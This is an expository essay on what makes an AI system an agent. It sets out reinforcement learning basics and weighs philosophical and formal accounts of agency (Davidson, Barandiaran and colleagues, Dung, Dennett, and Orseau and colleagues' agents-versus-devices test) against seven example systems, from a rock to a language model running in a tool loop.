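# What makes an AI system an agent, and what goal-conditioned reinforcement learning shows about it

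## The terms, and seven systems to test definitions on

An agent is a system that acts to bring about goals. People are agents, and on most accounts so are many animals. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which AI systems, if any, are agents. They disagree mostly about what else the word requires, such as whether the system must have learned its behaviour, or whether it is enough that the easiest way to predict the system is to assume it wants something. The question matters in practice because much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems that competently pursue goals nobody meant them to have, and this worry presupposes that the systems pursue goals.

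In reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from numerical feedback on what it does, researchers call every learning system an "agent". This is a convention, and it doesn't settle what makes a system an agent. In a footnote to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) remark that they write "agent" and "environment" where engineers write "controller" and "controlled system", because the words mean something to a wider audience. Calling a controller an agent does not make it pursue goals. The field also has no theory of agents behind the word. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but no standard model of an agent. A researcher asked for one might offer a popular learning algorithm, but an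 algorithm is only one thing that could drive an agent.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, which divides time into steps. At step t, the system receives a description of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later, the environment returns a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁, and the loop repeats. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Often the system receives less information than the full state, such as a camera image, which researchers call an observation.

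A policy is the rule by which the system maps what it has observed to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Training changes the policy so as to increase the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. Where the interaction has no natural end, that sum can grow without limit. Researchers therefore discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

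Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The study notes *3.1 The Agent-Environment Interface* (2021) explain that the sum stays finite if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and that only the immediate reward counts if γ is 0.

Sutton and Barto use the example of a robot that earns a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects. Suppose two cans lie at its wheels. It can pick them up, which ends the episode with a reward of 2. Or it can drive into the next room (reward 0), cross the room (reward 0) and pick up three cans there (reward 3). With γ = 0.9, staying has a return of 2 and going has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so going is better. With γ = 0.5, going has a return of only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The two returns are equal when 3γ² = 2, at a γ of about 0.82.

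The value of a state is the return to expect from that state under a given policy. If the robot's policy is to toss a fair coin between staying and going, its starting state has a value, at γ = 0.9, of (2 + 2.43) / 2, or about 2.2. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s. At the outset the system has no reliable estimates of these numbers. A common method called Q-learning improves them by moving each estimate in the direction of an error term:

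R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action in the new state, and Q(s, a) is the estimate being corrected. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and the robot applies each correction in full. On its first trip through the next room, the only estimate that changes is the one for the last action, picking up the three cans, which rises to 3. On the second trip, the estimate for crossing the room rises to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. On the third, the estimate for driving in rises to 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43, which exceeds the 2 available from the nearer cans. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, emphasises this backward movement of credit. The robot comes to favour driving in, which earns nothing by itself, because it makes a reward possible two steps later.

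We can't assume that a system's reward is its goal. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis supports that assumption, since it holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan answer that this is true only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires a definite preference between every pair of experiences, so no reward function of the usual kind can express the preferences of a person who finds a walk on the beach and a breakfast incomparable.

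The way the textbook separates agent from environment also fits poorly with the idea that agents are a natural kind. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. That includes a robot's motors and sensors, as well as the computation of its reward, even when this runs on a chip inside the robot. They add that a designer may draw the boundary in different places for different purposes, and that one complicated robot may contain several agents. In this sense, an "agent" is a role in a diagram that many different things can fill.

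Supervised learning, the other main method discussed here, has no such loop. The trainer supplies a fixed set of inputs, each paired with its correct output, and an algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs come close to the correct ones. Butlin identifies two differences. First, the feedback in supervised learning specifies the right answer, whereas a reward only scores the answer given. Second, a supervised system's outputs don't affect its later inputs. A classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph, while a robot that turns the wrong way ends up in a different room. To do well over a whole episode, a reinforcement learning system has to exploit how its actions affect what it faces next.

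The robot in the example has one fixed task, which its reward defines. A goal-conditioned policy instead takes a goal, such as a target position, as an input alongside its observations, so it can act differently for different goals with the same parameters. People use "goal" for three things that can differ: the training objective, which is what training rewards; the goal input, which is what someone tells the system to achieve when it runs; and the attributed goal, which is what an observer infers the system is pursuing.

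### Which sense of agency is at issue

*Intelligent Agents*, from Russell and Norvig's leading AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This is the broadest sense of the term in computer science. Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour with a function that maps each percept sequence (the complete history of what the agent has sensed) to an action. Their simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

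Russell and Norvig recognise that their definition is broad. They write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the percepts "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. Their definition therefore doesn't compete with the ones in later sections, which address a different question.

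The narrower sense adds the goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and reports that accounts in biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems roughly agree on this. Computer scientists have worded the goal requirement in various ways. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. One, by Franklin and Graesser (1997), requires the system to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Another, by Shavit and colleagues (2023), requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. The definitions disagree on questions such as what makes an agenda a system's own.

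The standard for agency is still meant to be low. Butlin writes about minimal agency, the least that separates agents from non-agents. He doesn't consider the human abilities to make plans, feel emotions and reflect on motives essential to it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise don't require human-like mental states. In their example, a robot may navigate a room and carry out complex tasks there without having human-like beliefs about the room.

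Three other questions lie close by, and it helps to keep them apart from this one.

Intelligence is roughly how well a system solves problems, not whether it steers anything towards a goal. It is an open question whether either requires the other, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues say the relationship is not yet well understood.

Consciousness concerns whether there is anything it is like to be the system. *Agency* in AI research usually refers to function, meaning what a system does and would do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes this distinction by contrasting functional with phenomenal characterisations. Butlin also treats sentience as a separate question in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*. He defines it as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, and asks what a reinforcement learning system would need in order to have them.

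Calling a system an agent also does not settle whether it is morally responsible for its actions. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, defines an agent as responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. He asks whether a system built on reinforcement learning could ever meet that condition. Popular opinion seems to be against holding AI systems responsible. Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, cite a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba on fictional AI robots, in which respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible. The survey is evidence of people's attitudes, but it cannot show that those attitudes are right.

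### The seven systems

The seven cases below test definitions of agency. They range from a piece of stone to software that companies now market as agents. Several neighbouring cases differ in only one or two respects, so a definition that separates them needs a reason for treating those differences as important.

- A rock that happens to block a pipe. It has rolled down a slope and lodged in the mouth of a drain, and the ground above floods. Its effect on the world is large and steady. It has no sensors, nobody put it there, and it would lie in the same way if the water ran elsewhere.

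- A thermostat. A component inside it changes with the temperature of the room; when the room is too cold, that change switches the heating on, and when the room is warm enough the heating goes off. Its output affects its next input, as in the reinforcement learning loop. An engineer fixed the rule, and the device learns nothing.

- AlexNet, an image classifier that Krizhevsky and colleagues published in 2012. It is a deep neural network, and it assigns to each image a probability for each of 1,000 categories. In training it received labelled images, and after each one an algorithm adjusted the network's weights so as to make the correct label more probable. It learns, then, but which image comes next never depends on its answer.

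- An Atari player frozen after training. The model here is DQN, which Mnih and colleagues described in 2015 and which reached human-level performance on Atari games by combining Q-learning with a deep neural network. It receives the pixels on the screen, chooses among the moves open to a human player, and takes the game score as its reward. Training it on a new game destroys its ability at the old one. In the test case the engineers have stopped the training, so that DQN plays on with a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change. Stopping is common practice, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan complain that their field tends to picture learning as a search that ends once it has found a solution.

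- A robot arm with a goal-conditioned policy. The arm receives the angles and velocities of its joints, plus the position in which someone wants a block to end up, and it sets the voltages of its motors. Its policy too is frozen. Give it a different target and it moves differently, though nothing in its parameters has changed.

- A language model answering one prompt. Its developer first trained it on a large body of text to predict the next word, which closely resembles supervised learning. Many developers then add a round of reinforcement learning; OpenAI did so when it turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with human judgements of the replies as the standard. The model produces its answer a word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. When the answer is complete it stops, and it retains nothing for the next user.

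- The same model in a loop with tools and a task. A surrounding program gives the model an assignment, carries out the actions it selects (running code, searching the web, editing a file), feeds the results back as new input, and repeats. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts this arrangement with the bare model, which maps prompts to responses and keeps no state between them. In the loop, the system accumulates a history and generates its course of action as it goes. Yet the parameters are those of the model that answered the single prompt, and Foster grants that a model of this kind is a fixed function while it runs.

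## What philosophers require of an agent

### A belief, a desire and the right kind of cause

Most philosophers of action begin with what people do for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a standard conception of action from a standard theory. In the best-known version of the standard conception, an event is an action if someone did it intentionally under some description. For example, a woman who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar has done one thing. She turned on the light intentionally but did not alert the burglar intentionally, and the first description is enough to make what she did an action. According to the standard theory, it was intentional because the right sort of mental states caused it in the right way.

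Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, collects the 1963 paper that laid the groundwork for this theory, along with his later second thoughts. According to the paper, anyone who does something for a reason has two mental states:

- a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, and
- a belief that this action, under some description, is of that kind.

Pro attitudes include desires, duties, conventions and passing whims. They needn't be judgements about what is worth doing. In one of Davidson's examples, a man has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be a good idea. Davidson calls the pro attitude and the related belief together the primary reason for the action, and he claims that the primary reason is the action's cause.

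Davidson needs the second claim because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a man wants to annoy his neighbour and knows that mowing the lawn would do so, but he mows because the grass is long. Two belief-desire pairs make the mowing reasonable, but he mowed because of only one of them. Davidson explains the difference by saying that only that pair caused the mowing. He challenges anyone who rejects this to say what else "because" could mean here.

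Beliefs and desires can cause a movement without making it intentional. Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement and made it reasonable, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Requiring the belief and desire to first produce a desire to let go doesn't help, because that desire could also work by unnerving him. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions, and he later described the resulting account as incomplete and unsatisfactory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as the theory's most serious problem. A test for agency based on the theory would therefore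 lack an account of how beliefs and desires must cause an action.

The encyclopedia also reports Velleman's objection that people can disown the attitudes that move them, so a theory that mentions only attitudes leaves out the agent. Mele replied that someone who acts on a motive he disowns still takes part in the action, though in a defective way. In Mele's view, the theory explains intentional action in general and was not meant to explain human action at its best.

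Another objection, that the theory's requirements are too strict, matters more for machines. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Other philosophers attribute them more widely, but most defenders of the theory still require an agent to have internal states that represent the world and an ability to combine what they represent in practical reasoning. Many simple organisms seem to act without either. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) argues that philosophers who start from intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of more elementary kinds of action. One can save the theory by treating it as an account of one important kind of agency and allowing for simpler kinds, but then a system that doesn't meet its requirements may still be an agent.

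The rock and the thermostat don't meet the requirement of having beliefs and desires, at least if beliefs must be more than a convenient way for an observer to describe a system. AlexNet has internal states that carry information about photographs, but nothing in it functions as a desire. The frozen Atari player is harder to classify. Q-learning gives it an estimate of how good each move is, which combines what the move leads to, something a belief would represent, with how much that outcome is worth, something a desire would represent.

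Davidson requires a belief about the action, which for the robot arm would be that the voltages it applies will bring the block to the target position. The arm receives its target and its joint readings as separate inputs, but even if these count as a desire and beliefs, the readings are not a belief about what the voltages will do. A policy could produce the right voltages without any state that represents their effect, so the arm's movements alone don't show whether it meets Davidson's condition.

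A language model in a loop can write that the user wants a program's tests to pass and that changing a certain line will make them pass, and then change the line. The text contains everything in a primary reason. But the written reason may not have caused the change, just as a man who wants to annoy his neighbour by mowing his lawn may mow it for some other reason. The same model can write equally fluent reasons when it answers a single prompt, but then the only thing it does that could count as an action is give the answer.

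### Norms that come from staying in existence

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde started from bacteria instead of people and proposed three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for minimal agency.

The first requirement is individuality, which means that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only the observer's interest binds them together. If every boundary were like this, an agent would exist only because another agent had drawn a line around it, and that second agent would need a third to do the same for it. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some systems must set their own boundaries, as a living cell does by producing the membrane that encloses it.

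Their second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the agent is the source of its activity. They considered defining this by energy, so that an agent powers its own movements, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They also considered statistical influence, and found that it would hardly separate a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, since gravity dominates both descents. They settled on the idea that an agent changes the terms on which it and its environment interact:

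dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), for some interval of time

S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. Q stands for all the conditions that shape how they affect each other, and p for some of those conditions. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment influence each other. The third applies only to the system. By tensing her legs, the diver exchanges an interaction with solid ground for one with empty air, and then she falls as anyone would.

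The third condition is normativity, which means that an agent's actions must be governed by a goal or norm. A norm is something a system can fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to find food, but a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The norm must also belong to the system, so it isn't enough that an observer would call the outcome a success. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from a clearly bounded individual who supplies the energy for them, but they aren't actions, because they aren't governed by any goal or norm of that person.

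This last requirement is why Barandiaran and colleagues derive norms from self-maintenance. They wanted a standard of success that did not depend on an observer. In a cell, each chemical process depends on others in the network and helps to sustain others, and a process cut off from the network would run down. The network also needs certain conditions in its environment. Some outcomes therefore keep the cell going and others destroy it, and this difference follows from how the cell works. When a bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of nutrients, it regulates its interaction with its environment in a way that helps it survive. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that adaptively regulates its interaction with its environment, according to norms set by the conditions it needs to survive.

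Under these conditions, some living things do not count as agents at some moments. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits according to its own norms, but the mother is the one acting. A cell undergoing passive osmosis may also benefit without doing anything to cause it.

Being alive is sufficient for agency on this account, but not necessary. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk points out that none of the three conditions mentions life, and uses the account to argue that groups and human-machine combinations can be autonomous agents. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that patterns of brain activity, social habits or loops of sensing and moving could also sustain themselves in the required way. Barandiaran's later *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still grounds agency in self-maintaining systems, and traces it from the first protocells to human autonomy.

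None of the seven systems qualifies. The thermostat can fail to keep a room at 20 degrees, but its owner set that norm, and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. AlexNet's errors don't threaten it. The Atari player's parameters stay the same even if it loses every game. Someone supplies the robot arm's goal each time. Barandiaran and colleagues state the general rule that researchers should not treat a system that only optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency. They also require the regulation to come from the system as a whole. A policy network that commands a set of motors looks like the central controller they mean to exclude.

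The language model fails for the same reasons, with or without the loop. A looped model would come closer if it had to earn the money for its own computing time and would stop running if it didn't, because its activity would then help to sustain the process that produced that activity. Whether this would be enough depends on whether the model's parts also sustain one another, as the parts of a cell do.

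This definition of agency excludes a chess program because it has nothing at stake, even though it can steer almost any opening towards a win. People worried about machines that competently pursue unwanted goals will want a word for that ability, and the fact that the machine doesn't benefit will do little to reassure them. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that their definition won't fit every legitimate use of the term.

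### Agency in degrees

Under both accounts so far, a system either is an agent or isn't. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* instead describes a system's agency as a profile on five dimensions.

- Goal-directedness: there are states that the system tends towards in many situations and restores after disturbance. At a higher level, it represents what its actions lead to and what those outcomes are worth, and chooses accordingly.
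- Autonomy: the system starts its own activity, without someone setting it off each time. A high score also requires that it rely on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy: its behaviour changes the world without a human carrying out its suggestions. Changing a virtual world earns a low score.
- Planning: the system has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they make possible later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
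- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons. In Dung's view, it is sufficient for this to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them.

Dung treats the first dimension, goal-directedness, as basic. A robot that chose its movements at random might need no help from anyone, but it would have no goal to pursue independently, so he concludes that a system without minimal goal-directedness isn't an agent at all.

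The table applies his criteria to the seven systems. Dung himself discusses game-playing systems, robots and language models; the other entries are extrapolations.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | none | none | none | none | none |
| Thermostat | minimal | minimal | high | none | none |
| AlexNet | doubtful | none | none | none | none |
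| Frozen Atari player | minimal | at least minimal | low | minimal | none |
| Robot arm | minimal | once it has a target | high | minimal, if trained on reward | none |
| Language model, one prompt | minimal | none | none | slight | open |
| Language model in a loop | minimal | once it has a task | depends on its tools | greater | open |

Dung says one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, the looped model has more agency than the model answering one prompt. The thermostat and the Atari player can't be ranked because each scores higher on a different dimension: the thermostat changes a real room, and the Atari player has learned to value moves that lead to later rewards. This seems right, since it would be strange to insist that one of them must be the greater agent.

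The difficulty is in the first column, on which all the others depend. Dung adopts Dennett's view that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps us predict, understand or control the system. He denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because saying so wouldn't improve anyone's predictions and the calculator doesn't keep seeking out any state. But he grants that a large language model has the goal of predicting text accurately. Saying that AlexNet is trying to name the object in the picture predicts its output fairly well, but AlexNet doesn't restore any state after a disturbance. It therefore meets one half of Dung's criterion and not the other, and he doesn't say which half decides whether a system has a goal.

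Dung also assumes that artificial agency is at least conceivable, which Barandiaran and colleagues might not grant. He wants an account on which a system's origin and material don't matter, and he thinks an account that ruled out artificial agency couldn't describe how AI systems differ from one another. This is a good reason to want an account like his, but it is weaker evidence that the account describes what agency is. Dung leaves open whether his account does that or is only useful.

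### Whether the answer depends on the observer

The three accounts disagree about which systems are agents. Abel and colleagues offer an explanation in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, where they argue that whether a system is an agent is always relative to a reference frame. A frame consists of four commitments: where the system's boundary lies, which variables describe it, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They take their conditions for agency largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, but split normativity into two conditions, having a goal and adapting in light of it. They argue that each of the resulting four conditions depends on a choice.

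The claim about boundaries rests on cases where several boundaries seem reasonable. Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, who may treat it as an object or feel the ground through it as if it were part of the body. In reinforcement learning, one can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or around only its last few layers. Jiang proved that this choice can change important quantities, including which policy is best.

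Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings, a movement that begins in the bird, with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. To make this distinction exact, they use a causal definition of agents by Kenton and colleagues, who state that their results depend on the variables in the causal model. A system may therefore count as an agent under one choice of variables but not under another.

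The claim about goals is the boldest. Any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. For example, a broken thermostat stuck on a single setting could be said to have the goal of staying there. Work on inferring rewards from behaviour supports the point, since a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from silly ones, and Abel and colleagues count it as part of the frame.

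Finally, Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system seems adaptive depends on which of its outputs one compares. A frozen policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which looks adaptive, but it always gives the same output for the same input, as a fixed rule would. They cite an earlier theorem that any policy counts as adaptive or not depending on which changes in behaviour one treats as meaningful.

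These four arguments vary in strength. Abel and colleagues allow that the boundary may be a special case, because choosing a boundary means choosing which system to ask about. The person and the person with the stick are different systems, so it is not surprising that they have different properties. The same is true of a language model and the loop built around it.

It may also be possible to find boundaries in a system's own dynamics. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, defines an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Biehl measures this by dividing the pattern into parts and comparing the probability of the whole with the product of the parts' probabilities. Suppose each of two cells is lit half the time. If they were independent, both would be lit with probability 0.25. If the actual probability is 0.4,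 the ratio is 1.6 and its logarithm is positive, so each lit cell makes the other more likely to be lit. For larger patterns, Biehl takes the lowest value over all possible divisions, so a pattern made of two unrelated things can't score well. However, the calculation is infeasible for large systems, a soap bubble counts as an entity, and Biehl leaves goals undefined. Someone must also choose the variables before the method can find any boundaries.

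The adaptivity argument seems to reveal an ambiguity in the word "adaptation" more than a form of relativity. The frozen Atari player responds to the screen but no longer learns from it. Two observers can agree on both facts and still disagree about whether the player adapts, because one counts any response as adaptation and the other counts only learning.

The four claims also do not establish the conclusion. Depending on the claim, Abel and colleagues hold that "many" systems, "nearly all" systems, or at least some get different verdicts in different frames, so other systems could get the same verdict in every reasonable frame. For example, as long as the rock in the pipe stays lodged, it lies the same way whatever the water does, so it fails to adapt even if any change of output counts as adapting. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and offer neither a formal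 definition of frames nor a proof.

Even if the conclusion holds, some frames may still be better than others. Abel and colleagues repeatedly use the word "arbitrary", but their examples show only that one could choose a different frame. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and each is a fact once we specify the frame. Physicists can also convert one speed into the other. Nobody has yet supplied a comparable rule for frames of agency, and without one the comparison with physics is only suggestive.

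Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one principle for choosing a frame, but leave it for further research. It works well for their own example. If we attribute to a working thermostat the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, we can predict that the heating will come on when someone opens a window in January. If we attribute to the broken thermostat the goal of staying on one setting, we can predict no more than if we just call it stuck. But the principle can't settle everything, because it depends on what we want to predict and what we already know. An engineer with a wiring diagram can predict the thermostat's behavior just as well without attributing goals to it. To predict the next word a language model will produce, we should probably draw the boundary around the model, but to predict which files will have changed by morning, we should draw it around the whole loop.

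Norms grounded in self-maintenance may still be an exception to the claim about goals. Abel and colleagues loosened the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009. They require an agent to have a boundary and goals, whereas the original requires it to produce its own boundary and its own norms. This matters because Barandiaran and colleagues chose the stronger wording so that an agent's norms would not depend on an observer. A rock has no network of processes that would run down if it failed to convince us, so on their account convincing us is not a goal of the rock, whatever an observer's interests are.

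Abel and colleagues could answer that "only self-maintenance counts" is a principle for picking out meaningful goals, and so belongs to a frame. But this would make their claim much less interesting, because whether a whale is a mammal also depends on what we decide "mammal" means, and no one thinks that whales are mammals only relative to an observer.

A better reply is that self-maintenance rules out the silly goals but still leaves some choices to the observer. Barandiaran and colleagues allow several self-sustaining networks to overlap in the same material. A smoker's habit, for example, may maintain itself while damaging the smoker's lungs, so whether lighting a cigarette meets a norm depends on which network one considers. They also admit that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a change in the terms of an interaction or as another variable within it, so their second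 condition depends partly on the observer. Nor does self-maintenance support the claim that the frozen Atari player has a goal, since winning or losing doesn't affect whether the player continues to exist. Anyone who makes that claim will have to justify it in some other way, most plausibly by showing that attributing a goal to the player predicts what it does.

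## Measuring goals from behaviour

### Belief and desire as successful prediction

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having them.

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one works from the laws of physics and the state of the machine's components. From the design stance, one works out what the program will do if nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. One then looks for the best move and expects the computer to play it. A human opponent usually has to rely on the intentional stance, because calculating the physics would take far too long and few players know the program.

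Many people would accept the intentional stance as a useful trick. Dennett went further and claimed that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in great quantity. His account avoids Davidson's problem of saying how beliefs and desires must cause an action, because it doesn't require an observer to find a separate inner state for each belief.

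The claim seems to make agency depend on who is watching. Dennett accepted this in part, writing that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for explaining and predicting it. But he also thought that the intentional stance identifies something real. In a passage from "True Believers", reproduced on a Lancaster University web page called *The intentional stance*, he compares an Earthling, who predicts people from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who charts physical paths. Anyone without the intentional stance would marvel that the Earthling's predictions come true despite all the twists in the Martian's charts. Dennett explains that human affairs contain patterns that persist despite physical disturbances, and that we describe these patterns when we talk about beliefs and desires. For example, a woman with a ticket for the 8.15 train will probably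 be on the platform at 8.10 whether she walks or cycles, and if one street is closed she will take another.

A thermostat also fits the stance, since we can say that it closed its switch because it perceived the cold and wanted the room warmer. Bennett discusses this case under a "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, and contrasts the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, set off by different sensory inputs. A physiologist is unlikely to find anything that these episodes share with one another and not with the rest of the animal's behaviour, so the goal of getting food groups them in a way that physiology doesn't. One mechanism already explains everything the thermostat does, so saying that it wants warmth adds no such grouping. A language model in a loop is more like the animal. It may get a program's tests to pass by editing a line,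 installing a missing library or looking up an error message, and the goal is the most obvious thing that connects these actions.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post on AI safety, concludes from Dennett's view that people should discuss how useful it will be to treat future AI systems as agents, instead of debating whether they will "be agents". Usefulness comes in degrees, and several groups of researchers have tried to measure it.

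### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a statistical comparison. They take a system that receives inputs and returns outputs, and calculate how well two hypotheses predict the outputs:

- The device hypothesis is that the system follows a mechanical rule, which maps what has happened so far to probabilities for the next output.
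- The agent hypothesis is that the system has a goal and nearly always takes one of the best actions for reaching it. With a small probability ε it takes some other action.

Neither hypothesis specifies which rule or which goal, so each one averages over many candidates. Write x for the inputs and y for the outputs. Then

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x), summed over rules d

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), summed over goals u

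Here d(y | x) is the probability of the observed outputs if the system follows rule d, π_u(y | x) is their probability if it pursues goal u, and the weights w express how plausible each candidate was beforehand. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

The averaging penalises flexible hypotheses. A hypothesis broad enough to fit any behaviour has to spread its weight over many candidates, so it gives a low probability to whatever behaviour occurs.

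Orseau and colleagues applied the formula to a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, each move depends on the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle's goal is to reach one of the four balloons. The researchers chose the triangle's paths themselves. For six of them, the table shows minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis gave to the path, in nats. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

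| Path | Device | Agent | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, narrowly |

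The difference of 6.85 nats on the straight path means odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The result for the roundabout path is more impressive because it shows that a system can be clumsy and still count as pursuing a goal. The balloon was hard to reach, so a triangle without that goal would probably not have got there.

The result for the wall-following path matches a common intuition. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the triangle's moves very well, so we don't need to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, though we could.

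Two of the results depended heavily on which hypotheses the observer considered. When the triangle changed its target, the agent hypothesis scored better than the device hypothesis only because the researchers had allowed for changes of goal. With a fixed goal, its score was 92.1, much worse than the device hypothesis (lower scores are better). The formula compares only two explanations, so it can strongly favour one when both are bad. On the random path, it gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is better than either hypothesis.

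The choice of prior weights also matters. A standard method, due to Solomonoff, gives a rule a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length as a computer program. But a program can contain a planner, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding the planning code, which lengthens the program by a fixed amount. Even a long record can therefore favour the agent hypothesis over the device hypothesis by no more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent hypothesis is not penalised for the time its planning takes, and everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. This may be a sensible repair, but it is hard to see what fact about the system makes a factor of two correct.

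Even without an exact formula, the comparison seems to give reasonable answers for familiar cases. Newtonian physics explains why a falling stone's path is a parabola, and the claim that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. For a thermostat, the rule and the goal are about equally simple to state, so Orseau and colleagues place it on the borderline. Their most interesting example is the policy network of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go well even when it only reacts to the position and doesn't search ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. The same reasoning applies to the frozen Atari player, at least in games it plays well, so on this measure a system can have a goal without continuing to learn.

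Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two objections. The first is that the method cannot detect agency in a system with very few possible behaviours. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, "it goes left" is already about as short as a description can be, so describing the system's goal instead could not shorten it. Yet a person who makes one such choice is still an agent.

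The other objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may wrongly count a system as having a goal when its behaviour just happens to be optimal. The example given is the rock in the pipe, which blocks the water as well as any rock could but has no goal of doing so.

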